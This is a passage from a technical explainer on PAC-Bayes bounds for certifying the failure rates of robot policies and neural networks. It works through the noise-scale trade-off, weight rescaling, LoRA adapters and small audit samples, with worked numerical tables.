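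For neural networks, the observed rate r(Q) is difficult to calculate because it is an average over infinitely many possible weights. Majumdar and colleagues estimate it by drawing L sets of weights from the posterior and running each in all n environments. They then apply a Chernoff bound, with its own error probability δ′, to get an upper limit on r(Q) from the estimate, and use that limit in place of r(Q) in the theorem. The final certificate holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′.

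This can take millions of runs. In one simulated navigation task, Majumdar and colleagues used 100 environments and drew 30,000 policies, for a total of three million runs. At five minutes per run, a physical robot would need more than 28 years. Using fewer draws weakens the certificate. With δ′ = 0.001 and an estimated failure rate of 2%, the upper limit on r(Q) is 2.3% for 30,000 draws and 12.7% for 100 draws, before adding the theorem's allowance for unseen environments. A held-out audit of one fixed policy needs only one run per environment.

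### The square-root form and Catoni's form

Applying Pinsker's inequality, kl(q, p) ≥ 2(p − q)², to the theorem gives a square-root limit like Hoeffding's:

R(Q) ≤ r(Q) + √([KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n)).

The square-root form is easier to use in training because it separates the observed failure rate from a penalty for moving away from the prior. Like Hoeffding's limit, it is weak when failures are rare. Majumdar and colleagues minimise the square-root form during training and then report the limit from the kl form, which is valid because both forms follow from the same theorem.

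Catoni's form replaces binary kl in the proof with a function that depends on a positive number β. The sum that was at most 2√n is now at most 1, so the term ln(2√n) disappears:

R(Q) ≤ [1 − exp(−β r(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−β)).

The developer must choose β before seeing the data, and a poor choice loosens the bound. In the example with 1,000 episodes, β = 1 gives an upper limit of 5.1% on the failure rate, lower than the 5.8% from the kl form, but β = 0.1 gives 15.6% and β = 5 gives 10.8%. The developer can try several values by using the union bound. With ten values, each gets an error probability of δ/10, which raises the limit at β = 1 to 5.5%.

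Foong and colleagues prove that for any particular dataset, Catoni's form with the best β is at least as tight as any other bound of this general type. A developer can't use their result to choose β, because the best value depends on the data.

The table compares several forms of the bound on the same example. McAllester's early bound for continuous weights, as Alquier states it, has a square root like the one above but with much larger constants. The older kl form, which Maurer improved, has ln(2n) in place of ln(2√n) and divides by n − 1.

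| Form of the bound | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| McAllester's early bound | 15.8% |
| Square-root form | 11.3% |
| Older kl form | 6.2% |
| Maurer's kl form | 5.8% |
| Catoni's form, β = 1 | 5.1% |

### Training and certifying on the same data

A held-out bound becomes invalid if the developer uses the same episodes to choose the policy. An unlucky sample of episodes gives a bound below the true failure rate, and which samples are unlucky depends on the policy, so the developer may choose a policy for which the sample is unlucky.

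In the PAC-Bayes proof, the unlucky samples are those for which M exceeds 2√n/δ. M depends on the prior but not on the posterior, so the set of unlucky samples is the same for every posterior the developer considers. For any other sample, the inequality holds for all posteriors at once, including one that training has fitted closely to the sample. Such a posterior may have a very low observed failure rate, but it will usually also have a large KL divergence from the prior.

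The developer can therefore use all n episodes for both training and certification, compare thousands of posteriors and report the one with the lowest limit. For Catoni's form with a fixed β, Alquier shows that the posterior with the lowest limit is found by multiplying each policy's prior probability by e^(−β) for each of its failures in the sample, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 1, each failure reduces a policy's weight before rescaling to 37% of its previous value. This distribution, called the Gibbs posterior, is easy to calculate for a short list of policies but not for a neural network, so developers usually search among Gaussian distributions instead.

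The bound also holds regardless of how the developer finds the posterior. Majumdar and colleagues, for example, trained their obstacle-avoidance policies with a smooth score based on the distance to the nearest obstacle, because a score that only records whether the robot collided gives gradient descent no indication of how to improve. They calculated the certificate from actual collisions.

The posterior is the only thing a developer can choose freely after seeing the data. A developer who tries ten priors on the certifying sample and reports the best result must divide δ by ten, which adds 2.3 to the numerator of the allowance. Changing the definition of failure after seeing the results creates the same problem.

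### From predictions to policies

McAllester's theorem was about classifiers, which make one prediction for each input. Majumdar and colleagues apply it to policies by treating a whole episode, with all its decisions, as one prediction.

| Supervised learning | Policy learning |
|---|---|
| Input, such as an image | Environment, such as an obstacle field |
| Prediction | Rollout, the full sequence of states and actions |
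| Loss, such as 1 for a wrong label | Cost, such as 1 for a collision |

This works because the proof assumes very little about the learning problem. It requires a number between 0 and 1 for each combination of weights and environment, and the environments must be independent. It doesn't matter how the number is produced, so the robot can have nonlinear dynamics, a camera and a large neural network, and the steps within an episode can depend on one another in any way.

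The reduction has three main assumptions. The environments must be independent draws from one distribution. The cost must lie between 0 and 1, which a developer can arrange for any bounded cost by rescaling. The developer must also be able to determine any policy's cost in each sampled environment. Training and certification both depend on this, because the developer has to compare many policies on the same sample.

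A simulator meets the third condition, and so does a physical task that the developer can reset, such as grasping the same object again. A language-model judge meets it easily, since any number of judges can read the same stored prompt and response. Records of a system in use usually do not meet it. If a delivery robot crosses a busy street once, its log shows what happened under the policy it was using, but not how pedestrians would have reacted to another policy.

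Majumdar and colleagues first assume that a given policy always produces the same outcome in a given environment. In practice, a motor might slip or a sensor might return a slightly different reading on a second run. They handle this by having the system draw the random disturbances along with its weights. The developer can't control the disturbances, so they have the same distribution under the prior and the posterior. If they are also independent of the weights, they add nothing to the KL divergence. The only extra step is averaging over them when estimating r(Q).

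### A case with fifty policies

Suppose a developer has 50 candidate policies and gives each a prior probability of 1/50. If the posterior gives policy i a probability q_i, the KL divergence is

Σ q_i ln(50 q_i) = ln 50 − Σ q_i ln(1/q_i).

The last sum is the entropy of the posterior, which is never negative, so the KL divergence is at most ln 50, or about 3.9. It reaches this value when the posterior puts all its weight on one policy. If the posterior divides its weight equally among m policies, the KL divergence is ln(50/m).

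Suppose the developer runs all 50 policies in the same 100 environments and divides the posterior equally among m policies that never failed. The table gives the upper limit on the average failure rate of those m policies at 95% confidence. The last column uses a version of Catoni's bound for posteriors with no observed failures, 1 − exp(−(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n), which does not require choosing β.

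| Policies in the posterior | KL divergence | Limit from the kl form | Limit from Catoni's form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.91 | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 1.61 | 7.3% | 4.5% |
| 25 | 0.69 | 6.5% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 0 | 5.8% | 3.0% |

If the posterior includes only one policy, Catoni's limit equals the union bound's limit for the best of 50 candidates. If it includes all 50, Catoni's limit equals the ordinary held-out limit for a single policy, because the developer has not used the data to choose a policy. In between, the limit falls as the posterior includes more policies. The 3.6% limit applies to a policy that the system picks at random from the 25 for each episode. The developer could still claim only a 6.7% limit for any particular one of them.

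The kl form is noticeably worse here because ln(2√n) is as large as ln(1/δ) when there are 100 episodes and δ is 0.05. With more data, both this term and the penalty for choosing among 50 policies become minor. At 10,000 episodes, ln 50 adds only 0.0004 to the allowance.

Spreading the posterior over more policies can raise the upper limit on the failure rate if the added policies fail more often. Suppose the best of the 50 policies fails in 8% of 1,000 environments. The kl form gives an upper limit of 12.6% on its failure rate. A posterior divided equally among ten policies that fail in 8.4% of environments on average has almost the same limit, because the lower KL divergence makes up for the extra failures. If the ten policies failed any more often, the developer would get a lower limit by choosing the best one alone.

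Majumdar and colleagues tested this kind of finite list on a simulated ground robot with 50 steering rules and a uniform prior. Using 100 environments, they certified with 99% confidence that the collision rate was at most 17.8%. They estimated the true rate at 8.7% from 100,000 further environments.

A neural network represents far more than 50 possible policies. Alquier describes a small image classifier with 1,000,100 weights, each either +1 or −1. Under a uniform prior, choosing one setting of the weights gives a KL divergence of 1,000,100 × ln 2, or about 693,000. With 10,000 examples and no observed errors, the kl form gives an upper limit indistinguishable from 100%. With a million examples the limit is 50%, which is still useless for a classifier that chooses between two labels.

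The limit is lower if the exact values of many weights don't matter. Suppose half of the weights in this classifier could be set at random without causing any errors on the million examples. A posterior that fixes the other half and leaves these random has half the KL divergence, and the limit falls to 29%. If weights can take any real value, the posterior needs some randomness, because a posterior concentrated on a single point has an infinite KL divergence from any continuous prior.

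## How the noise scale trades a tighter bound against a worse policy

The noise scale σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in the policy's weights. Increasing σ reduces the KL divergence from the prior, which tightens the bound, but it also makes the policy fail more often. An intermediate value of σ therefore gives the best certificate, which can still be much weaker than a bound computed from held-out data.

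### The KL divergence between two Gaussians

Suppose a network has d weights. The prior is a Gaussian distribution with mean w0 and covariance matrix Σ_P, and the posterior is one with mean w and covariance matrix Σ_Q. A covariance matrix records how much noise each weight receives and how the noise in different weights is correlated. The KL divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = ½ [(w − w0)ᵀ Σ_P⁻¹ (w − w0) + tr(Σ_P⁻¹ Σ_Q) − d + ln(det Σ_P / det Σ_Q)],

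where tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) and det is the determinant. The term containing w − w0 measures how far the posterior's centre lies from the prior's, relative to the prior's noise. The other terms compare the amount and shape of the noise, and they cancel when the two covariance matrices are equal.

In the simplest case, the prior and the posterior both add independent noise with the same σ to every weight. The formula then reduces to

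KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w0‖² / (2σ²),

where ‖w − w0‖ is the straight-line distance between the two centres. Doubling σ divides the KL divergence by four.

The developer must choose the prior's centre w0 without looking at the certifying episodes. The centre can be zero or the random weights from which training starts. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, got much better bounds with the random weights than with zero. The centre can also be the weights of a policy trained on separate data, which may be considerably closer to the deployed policy's weights.

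### Why noise makes the policy worse

Let L(w) be the failure rate as a smooth function of the weights, and let ξ be a vector of d independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For small σ, Taylor's theorem gives

L(w + σξ) ≈ L(w) + σ Σ g_i ξ_i + (σ²/2) Σ H_ij ξ_i ξ_j.

Here g_i is the slope of L along weight i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe the curvature. On average, the slopes have no effect, because the noise is as likely to raise a weight as to lower it. The product ξ_i ξ_j averages 0 when i and j differ and 1 when they are the same. The noisy policy's failure rate is therefore

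average of L(w + σξ) ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) tr(H).

If the curvature is small in most directions, the weights lie in a flat minimum, and the policy tolerates a lot of noise. Dziugaite and Roy trace this idea to Hinton and van Camp (1993) and Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), who connected flatness with the precision needed to write down the weights. In a sharp minimum, rounding the weights causes extra errors, so an accurate description takes more digits.

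The curvature formula doesn't apply directly to an observed failure rate. Each episode scores 0 or 1, so a tiny change in the weights usually changes no outcome and occasionally flips one. The observed rate is therefore a step function of the weights, with zero curvature between the steps and undefined curvature at them. The true failure rate averages over all possible environments, which usually smooths out the steps. The developer can instead replace the 0-or-1 score with a smooth substitute. Dziugaite and Roy trained with the logistic loss, scaled so that it is never below the 0–1 loss, and computed the final certificate from actual errors.

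The two formulas together show what the developer can and can't gain by adjusting σ. If we multiply the KL divergence by the added failure rate, σ cancels:

[‖w − w0‖² / (2σ²)] × [(σ²/2) tr(H)] = ‖w − w0‖² tr(H) / 4.

The certificate is close to its best when the KL divergence divided by n, the number of episodes, roughly equals the failure rate added by the noise. Both are then about ½ ‖w − w0‖ √(tr(H)/n), which shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A held-out limit for a policy that never fails shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n.

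### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose training moved the weights a distance of 2 from the prior's centre, so the KL divergence is 2/σ². The developer has 1,000 episodes and wants 95% confidence. The centre policy fails in 2% of episodes, and the noisy policy's observed failure rate is 0.02 + 2σ², which corresponds to a trace of 4. The table gives the upper limit on the noisy policy's true failure rate from Maurer's kl form.

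| Noise scale σ | KL divergence | Observed failure rate of the noisy policy | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 800 | 2.5% | 61% |
| 0.10 | 200 | 4.0% | 29% |
| 0.17 | 69 | 7.8% | 22% |
| 0.20 | 50 | 10.0% | 23% |
| 0.30 | 22 | 20.0% | 31% |

At σ = 0.05, the noisy policy is almost as good as the centre policy, but the KL divergence is nearly as large as the number of episodes. Raising σ to 0.30 makes the KL divergence small, but the noisy policy then fails one time in five. The lowest upper bound on the failure rate is about 22%, near σ = 0.17, where the noisy policy fails about four times as often as the centre policy the developer trained.

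If the developer instead runs the centre policy on 1,000 fresh episodes and sees 20 failures, the exact binomial upper limit on its failure rate is about 2.9%. The developer can't train on those episodes, whereas the PAC-Bayes certificate can use the training episodes. But a developer with only 1,000 episodes in total could train on 500 and hold out the rest. If the policy still failed in 2% of the held-out episodes, the limit would be 3.4%. Training on fewer episodes would have to raise the failure rate to about 19% before the held-out limit was as weak as the PAC-Bayes one.

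A flatter minimum makes the best limit much lower. If the trace were a tenth as large, making the noisy policy's failure rate 0.02 + 0.2σ², the best limit would be about 10%, at σ ≈ 0.31. With the original trace and 10,000 episodes, the best limit would be about 9%. A held-out audit with 200 failures in 10,000 episodes would give a limit of 2.2%.

Real networks may tolerate less noise than this example assumes. Dziugaite and Roy drew their initial weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.04, truncated at two standard deviations. Noise with σ = 0.17 on every weight would be several times larger than most of those weights.

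### Choosing the noise after seeing the data

In the equal-variance case, trying several values of σ and reporting the best certificate is invalid without a correction, because changing σ changes the prior as well as the posterior. As with any choice among priors, the developer can fix a grid of values in advance and apply the union bound. In the worked example, correcting for a grid of 20 values raises the best limit from 22.3% to 22.7%. No correction is needed if the developer chooses σ using episodes not used to compute the certificate.

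Fixing the prior's noise and varying only the posterior's may be simpler, and the theorem allows it without a further correction, but a mismatch between the two adds a lot to the KL divergence in a large network. If the posterior's variance is 10% larger than the prior's on each of a million weights, the divergence rises by about 2,300.

Dziugaite and Roy therefore used a fine grid for the prior's variance, 0.1 × e^(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, …. Neighbouring values differ by about 1%, so rounding the best variance to the nearest one adds only about 6 to the KL divergence of a network with a million weights. The grid is infinite, but the developer can still use the union bound by giving value j an error probability of 6δ/(π²j²), because these probabilities add up to δ. Dziugaite and Roy started their search at a variance of e^(−6), or about 0.0025, which is near j = 370. Choosing that value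 adds about 12 to the numerator of the allowance, which is small compared with the KL divergences above 5,000 that they obtained.

### Different noise for different weights

Some weights matter much more than others, so giving them all the same noise is wasteful. If the prior has variance λ on every weight and the posterior has variance s_i on weight i, the KL divergence becomes

KL(Q‖P) = ½ Σ [(w_i − w0_i)²/λ + s_i/λ − 1 + ln(λ/s_i)].

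A weight that has no effect on the policy can keep the prior's mean and variance and then adds nothing to the sum. A weight that must be accurate to a hundredth of the prior's standard deviation adds about 4.1, even if training has not moved it. This is close to ln 100 ≈ 4.6, the information needed to pick one of a hundred equally likely values. Hinton and van Camp noticed this connection with description length.

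For Catoni's form with a fixed β, we can find the best variances by setting the derivative to zero. Under the same curvature approximation,

s_i = 1 / (1/λ + nβ h_i),

where h_i is the curvature along weight i. Suppose the prior's standard deviation is 0.2, there are 1,000 episodes and β = 1. A weight with no curvature keeps a standard deviation of 0.2, while one with a curvature of 1 gets about 0.03. These variances belong to the posterior, so choosing them needs no union bound.

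### The extra runs that noise requires

The certificate depends on r(Q), the noisy policy's average failure rate over the sampled episodes, which the developer can only estimate. Majumdar and colleagues ran each sampled policy in every environment. *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (Langford and Caruana, 2001) describes an estimate that takes less computation. Each run uses freshly drawn weights and one random training example, so it is an independent trial that fails with probability r(Q), and the Chernoff limit for an ordinary audit applies.

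In the worked example with σ = 0.17, suppose the developer allows an extra 1% chance of error for this estimate. With 1,000 noisy runs, the certified limit rises from 22% to about 26%. With 10,000, it rises to about 24%. These runs are in addition to those needed for training, and both limits are still far weaker than the 2.9% limit from 1,000 ordinary test runs.

Image classifiers take much less work to test. Dziugaite and Roy drew 150,000 networks from each posterior and tested every one on all 55,000 training images, more than eight billion classifications in all. This let them estimate the noisy network's training error to within 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

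### Early experiments on neural networks

Langford and Caruana made an early attempt to compute such a certificate for a neural network. They trained networks with two hidden units on only 100 or 200 examples. One task was artificial, and only one of its 25 inputs carried information about the label. The other used the public ADULT data set.

Their method measures how sensitive the network is to noise in each weight.

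1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. For each weight in turn, find how much noise lowers the training accuracy by a target amount, such as 1 or 5 percentage points, while the other weights stay fixed.
3. Apply all the noise at once. This usually causes too many errors, so shrink it by a common factor until the total loss of accuracy equals the target.
4. Estimate the noisy network's training error by sampling, and calculate the PAC-Bayes limit.

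The limits were two to three orders of magnitude below the best earlier bound for a network without noise. This comparison is rough, because the theorem behind the earlier bound leaves a constant unspecified and Langford and Caruana had to guess it. They also point out that their own limit can never exceed 100%, while the earlier bound can. But the numerator of their allowance stayed below 100 for a sample of 100 examples, so their limit did exclude some error rates.

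The noise raised the true error less than they expected. On the ADULT data, they chose it to raise the training error by 1 percentage point, and the true error typically rose by only about half a point. When they varied the target increase in training error, the certified limit first fell and then rose, the same trade-off as in the worked example. They also tested whether a developer could use the limit to decide when to stop training. The limit was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both tasks, while the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on one and 18,000 on the other.

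Testing one weight at a time stops working in large networks because almost any single weight can change without affecting the predictions. Dziugaite and Roy instead minimized the PAC-Bayes bound by gradient descent, adjusting the posterior's centre, the noise on every weight and the prior's variance together.

They turned the MNIST collection of handwritten digits into a two-class problem, with 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. They trained each network normally on 55,000 images, then minimised the bound for 200,000 further steps. The table shows their results for four of the networks and for one trained on random labels. Each certificate holds with 96.5% confidence.

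| Hidden layers | Weights | KL divergence | Test error before adding noise | Test error with noise | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 1.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 2 of 300 units | 326,000 | 5,791 | 1.5% | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| 3 of 600 units | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 1.3% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| 2 of 1,200 units | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| 1 of 600 units, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.8% | 50.3% | Vacuous |

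Across all six networks trained on true labels, the PAC-Bayes bounds on error ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%. The noisy networks' test errors were 3.2% to 3.5%, about twice those of the networks without noise, so the bounds were roughly five to six times the measured error rates. A Chernoff bound from held-out images was around 3%, and Dziugaite and Roy called their PAC-Bayes bounds loose by comparison.

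They wanted to explain why networks with many more weights than training examples still do well on new data, not to certify a product. Earlier theories gave only vacuous bounds. The random labels are a useful check because a network can memorise them but learns nothing from them that applies to new images. No valid bound could guarantee an error rate much below 50% in this case, and the PAC-Bayes bound was vacuous because the KL divergence was nearly four times the number of images.

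Later researchers treated the certificate as a goal in itself. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020) proposes "self-certified learning", which uses the whole data set for both training and certification. This is most attractive when data are scarce. MNIST has 10,000 spare test images, and the error bound computed from them was much lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate.

### Rescaling the weights

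One objection to these certificates is that the KL divergence depends on how a developer writes a network down, and not only on what the network does. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(x, 0), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, give the example of a network with two weights,

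f(x) = w2 max(w1 x, 0).

If we multiply w1 by 10 and divide w2 by 10, the output is the same for every input, but the KL divergence can change a lot. Suppose both weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 under the posterior, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the prior. The KL divergence is then 1. Rescaling the posterior's weights and their noise raises it to 99, although the noisy network behaves exactly as before. With 1,000 episodes and an observed failure rate of 2%, the certified limit would rise from 4.3% to 15.7%.

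Flatness has the same weakness. In this network, the curvature along each weight grows with the square of the other weight, so the rescaling can make the minimum look about fifty times sharper without changing the function. A claim that a policy lies in a flat minimum means little unless the developer also fixes the scale of the weights.

The objection shows that certificates can be needlessly loose, but they are still valid. Both limits in the example are correct, and the developer can report the lower one. The developer can also rescale the posterior without a union bound.

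Rouchouse and colleagues developed an algorithm that finds the best rescaling by adjusting one hidden unit's scale at a time, using a formula for the best value given the others. They prove that it converges to the single best solution when the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero. They tested it on MNIST classifiers with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, and on a network with about 5.2 million weights that classifies small colour photographs. Rescaling typically reduced the KL divergence to about a quarter of its original value and the certified limit to about half, which made some vacuous certificates non-vacuous.

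A more complete solution is to treat all weight settings that produce the same function as a single point, which gives what mathematicians call a quotient space. Aladrah and Anselmi (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds on Quotient Parameter Spaces*, prove that this change leaves the observed and true failure rates the same and never increases the KL divergence. They split the original KL divergence into two parts. One compares how the prior and the posterior spread their probability over different functions, and the other compares how they spread it among equivalent weight settings. Moving to the quotient space removes the second part, which is never negative and has no effect on behaviour.

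The remaining part is hard to calculate in practice. Rouchouse and colleagues explain that in a ReLU network it involves products of weights along each path from input to output. Products of Gaussian variables are not Gaussian, and different paths share weights, so there is generally no usable formula. Their rescaling algorithm gives an upper bound on the remaining part, which is enough for a valid certificate.

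Aladrah and Anselmi also propose a prior for the quotient space that accounts for how many weight settings produce each function. In a small regression experiment, it reduced the KL divergence by 41% and the certified limit by 21% on average. Both figures compare two priors on the quotient space, so they do not measure the benefit of switching to that space from the original weight space. In an experiment with attention, the core mechanism of language models, the improvement was smaller and depended on the prior's scale.

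Like rescaling, reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 600 units has 600! orderings. Dziugaite and Roy show that accounting for a set of such symmetries can reduce the KL divergence by at most the logarithm of their number, which is about 3,200 here. That would be large relative to their KL divergence of 5,144 for a network of this size, but it requires a prior that gives every ordering equal probability, and they found no practical way to calculate the reduction. They instead centre the prior on the random starting weights, which is easier to compute and helps because training tends to preserve the initial ordering.

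### The number of noisy weights

In the equal-variance formula, the KL divergence depends on the total distance and σ, not on the number of weights, so it need not be enormous for a modern network. A distance of 2 could mean that each of a million weights moved by 0.002. If a billion weights each moved by that amount, the distance would be about 63, and the KL divergence at σ = 0.17 would rise from 69 to about 69,000. The noise would also harm the policy more, because the trace adds up the curvature along every weight.

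Dziugaite and Roy's results suggest that the KL divergence grows much more slowly with network size in practice, at least for networks of their kind. Their largest network had seven times as many weights as their smallest but only about 1.5 times the KL divergence. The certified limit still rose from 17.0% to 22.3%, while the noisy test error barely changed.

One remedy is to add noise to fewer weights. Developers often adapt a large language model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. For a d × k weight matrix W0, the adapted matrix is W0 + BA, where B is d × r and A is r × k. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, but with r = 16, B and A together have only about 131,000. If the prior and posterior share the same frozen weights, those weights add nothing to the KL divergence.

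*The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives the KL divergence for equal noise on both factors, with a prior centred on zero, as

KL(Q‖P) = (‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) / (2σ²),

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. This follows directly from the general formula. But the derivation goes on to equate it with ‖BA‖²/(2σ²), which is wrong in general. If A and B are single numbers, both equal to 1, the correct value is 1/σ² and the second formula gives half of that. A certificate that understates the KL divergence is invalid. The rescaling problem also returns here, since multiplying A by 10 and dividing B by 10 leaves BA unchanged but changes the KL divergence.

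Another option is to add noise to only one of the factors. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds Gaussian noise to A and keeps B fixed to estimate how uncertain a model is about its answers. A PAC-Bayes certificate could use the same posterior, but only if the developer fixes B without using the certifying data. Otherwise, because B has no noise, the KL divergence from any continuous prior is infinite.

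Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, reports non-vacuous PAC-Bayes certificates for LoRA adapters on Llama-2 language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the derivation does not support them. It sets the prior's variance from the size of the trained adapter, so the prior depends on the certifying data, and it uses no grid or union bound to account for this. It also treats the product BA as having r(d + k) entries, which is the total number in B and A, when BA has dk.

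Guo also miscalculates the complexity term √(r(d + k)/N). For an adapter with r = 16 and d + k = 8,192, trained on 2,000 documents, Guo gives about 0.18, but the correct value is about 8.1 even before constants and logarithms, so the bound is vacuous. In the reported experiments, the bounds computed with documents as the unit all exceed 1, and only values below 1 are informative. The bounds of 0.82 to 0.92 that Guo calls non-vacuous are computed with individual tokens as the unit, although tokens in the same document are not independent.

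A noisy adapter can still have a valid certificate despite these errors. The general formula applies to the entries of A and B, and the developer can choose the prior's variance from a grid. Whether the certificate is useful depends on how far the entries move and how much noise can be added to them without making the policy much worse. The number of entries alone doesn't determine either.

A developer can also shrink the adapter much further. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies language models that learn from automatically checked answers. It certifies them with compression bounds, which grow with the length of the code needed to describe what the model learned. Standard LoRA has too many trainable numbers for these bounds to be non-vacuous, so the paper uses TinyLoRA, which combines a few fixed random matrices with parts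 of the original weights and trains only their mixing proportions. The whole update can depend on as few as one trainable number. Adding Gaussian noise to so few numbers would also keep the KL divergence small, provided that such a restricted update can still teach the policy its task.

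## What happens when the audit sample is small

Robot trials are slow and expensive, so a developer may have only a few dozen episodes. PAC-Bayes allows the same episodes to be used for both training and certification, and it can help only when that reuse is necessary. If training has already finished, a PAC-Bayes certificate is weaker than an exact binomial limit from the same audit.

### When training ends before the audit

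Suppose the developer freezes the trained weights before the auditor draws any episodes. The prior can depend on anything except the certifying data, so the developer can centre it on the frozen weights. If the prior and the posterior also have the same noise scale σ, they are the same distribution. The KL divergence is then zero for every σ, and the theorem becomes

kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ ln(2√n/δ) / n.

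Noise no longer helps, because the KL divergence is already zero. The developer can set σ to zero, because two identical distributions have zero KL divergence even when both put all their weight on one policy. The bound then covers the frozen policy itself, and is the ordinary Chernoff limit with an extra ln(2√n)/n in the allowance.

A developer who wants to deploy the noisy policy doesn't need PAC-Bayes either. The auditor can draw fresh weights at the start of each episode and run the policy once. Each run fails independently with probability R(Q), so the number of failures is binomial and the exact limit applies to the noisy policy. Foong and colleagues describe the same method for randomised classifiers. Estimating r(Q) for the PAC-Bayes bound, by comparison, can take thousands of runs per episode.

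### Thirty episodes

The table gives upper limits on the failure rate, computed from 30 episodes at 95% confidence. The Catoni column uses β = 2, chosen in advance, and a KL divergence of zero.

| Failures | Exact binomial | Chernoff | Catoni's form | kl form, KL = 0 | kl form, KL = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 11.0% | 16.4% | 29.3% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 17.7% | 17.7% | 25.1% | 37.9% |
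| 3 | 23.9% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 36.1% | 48.6% |

At n = 30, the extra term ln(2√n) is 2.4, almost as large as ln(1/δ), which is 3.0. The exact calculation gives an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate after 30 failure-free episodes, while the kl form needs 58 to reach the same limit. To certify a failure rate of at most 5%, the exact calculation needs 59 failure-free episodes and the kl form needs 119.

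Using the exact sum from Maurer's proof instead of 2√n lowers the limit for a clean record only slightly, from 16.4% to 15.4%.

Catoni's form does better, but it requires guessing the audit's result. With β = 10, the limit after an audit with no failures is 9.5%, which matches the exact limit to one decimal place, but the limit after an audit with one failure is 35%.

A KL divergence of 5 is tiny for a neural network. It means the posterior's centre is 3.2 standard deviations of the noise away from the prior's, measured across all the weights together.

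We can turn the kl form around to find how large the KL divergence may be. If the noisy policy never fails in n episodes, its certified limit is at most p* when

KL(Q‖P) ≤ n ln[1/(1 − p*)] − ln(2√n/δ).

The table gives this maximum at 95% confidence. A dash means that no KL divergence is small enough.

| Episodes | For a 50% limit | For a 20% limit | For a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 1.3 | – |
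| 100 | 63 | 16 | – |
| 1,000 | 686 | 216 | 44 |
| 10,000 | 6,923 | 2,223 | 505 |

A sample without failures is the most favourable case, since any observed failure lowers the maximum KL divergence allowed for a given sample size and failure-rate limit. A network with a KL divergence of 5,144, the smallest that Dziugaite and Roy reported for true labels, would need about 7,400 examples without an error for a 50% limit, and about 100,000 for a 5% limit.

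### The best bound this proof can give

Foong and colleagues asked whether a cleverer choice of formula could close the gap with the binomial limit. The proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem works for any convex function Δ(q, p) that compares an observed failure rate q with a true one p. It gives

Δ(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(I/δ)] / n.

I is the average of e^(nΔ(k/n, p)) over samples with true failure rate p, maximized over all p. It is at most 2√n for the binary kl and exactly 1 for Catoni's form.

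Foong and colleagues prove that no choice of Δ can give a limit below the U that solves

kl(r(Q), U) = [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)] / n.

This is the kl form without its ln(2√n) term. Catoni's form reaches this value only with the best β for the sample.

The proof shows that every Δ has a constant A such that Δ(q, p) is at most A + kl(q, p) for all q and p, and ln(I)/n is at least A. Making Δ larger doesn't help a developer, because it raises the allowance by at least as much. If a failure rate p satisfies kl(r(Q), p) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)]/n, the two inequalities keep Δ(r(Q), p) within its allowance, so the bound cannot rule out p.

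When the KL divergence is zero, U is the Chernoff limit, so PAC-Bayes bounds of this type can't match the exact binomial limit once there are failures. For one failure in 30 episodes, the lowest limit they could give is 17.7%, compared with the exact limit of 14.9%. Foong and colleagues conclude that a PAC-Bayes bound would need a different proof to reduce to the binomial limit.

"How Tight Can PAC-Bayes Be in the Small Data Regime?" leaves open whether some Δ, fixed in advance, always reaches the lower value. The paper trains a small neural network to represent Δ, minimising the average limit at n = 30. The network came very close to the lower value in simple cases, but training was unstable in two harder ones. The paper also finds that Catoni's form is not always the best choice when results vary between samples. For example, if the KL divergence is sometimes 1 and sometimes 100, the kl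 form can have a lower average limit than Catoni's form with the best fixed β.

### An experiment with 30 and 60 examples

The theorem compares bounds for a given posterior, but the choice of bound also affects training, because a held-out bound requires the developer to set data aside. Foong and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which each type of bound had its own learning algorithm.

Each task was to classify points on a line by whether a random smooth curve, drawn separately for each task, was above or below zero there. Each data set had 30 points, or 60 in a second version, and the certificates had 90% confidence.

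The learning algorithm was a neural network that took a data set and produced a classifier. For PAC-Bayes, it produced a Gaussian prior and posterior over the classifier's weights. Foong and colleagues trained these networks on 80,000 tasks to minimize the average certified limit, then tested them on 1,024 new tasks. Few developers have so many related tasks to train on, so the results show what each type of bound can achieve under very good conditions.

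The experiments set aside between 0% and 80% of the points. The test-set method trained on the set-aside points and computed its limit from the rest. The PAC-Bayes method used the set-aside points to choose the prior and computed its bound on the rest, but its posterior could use all the points.

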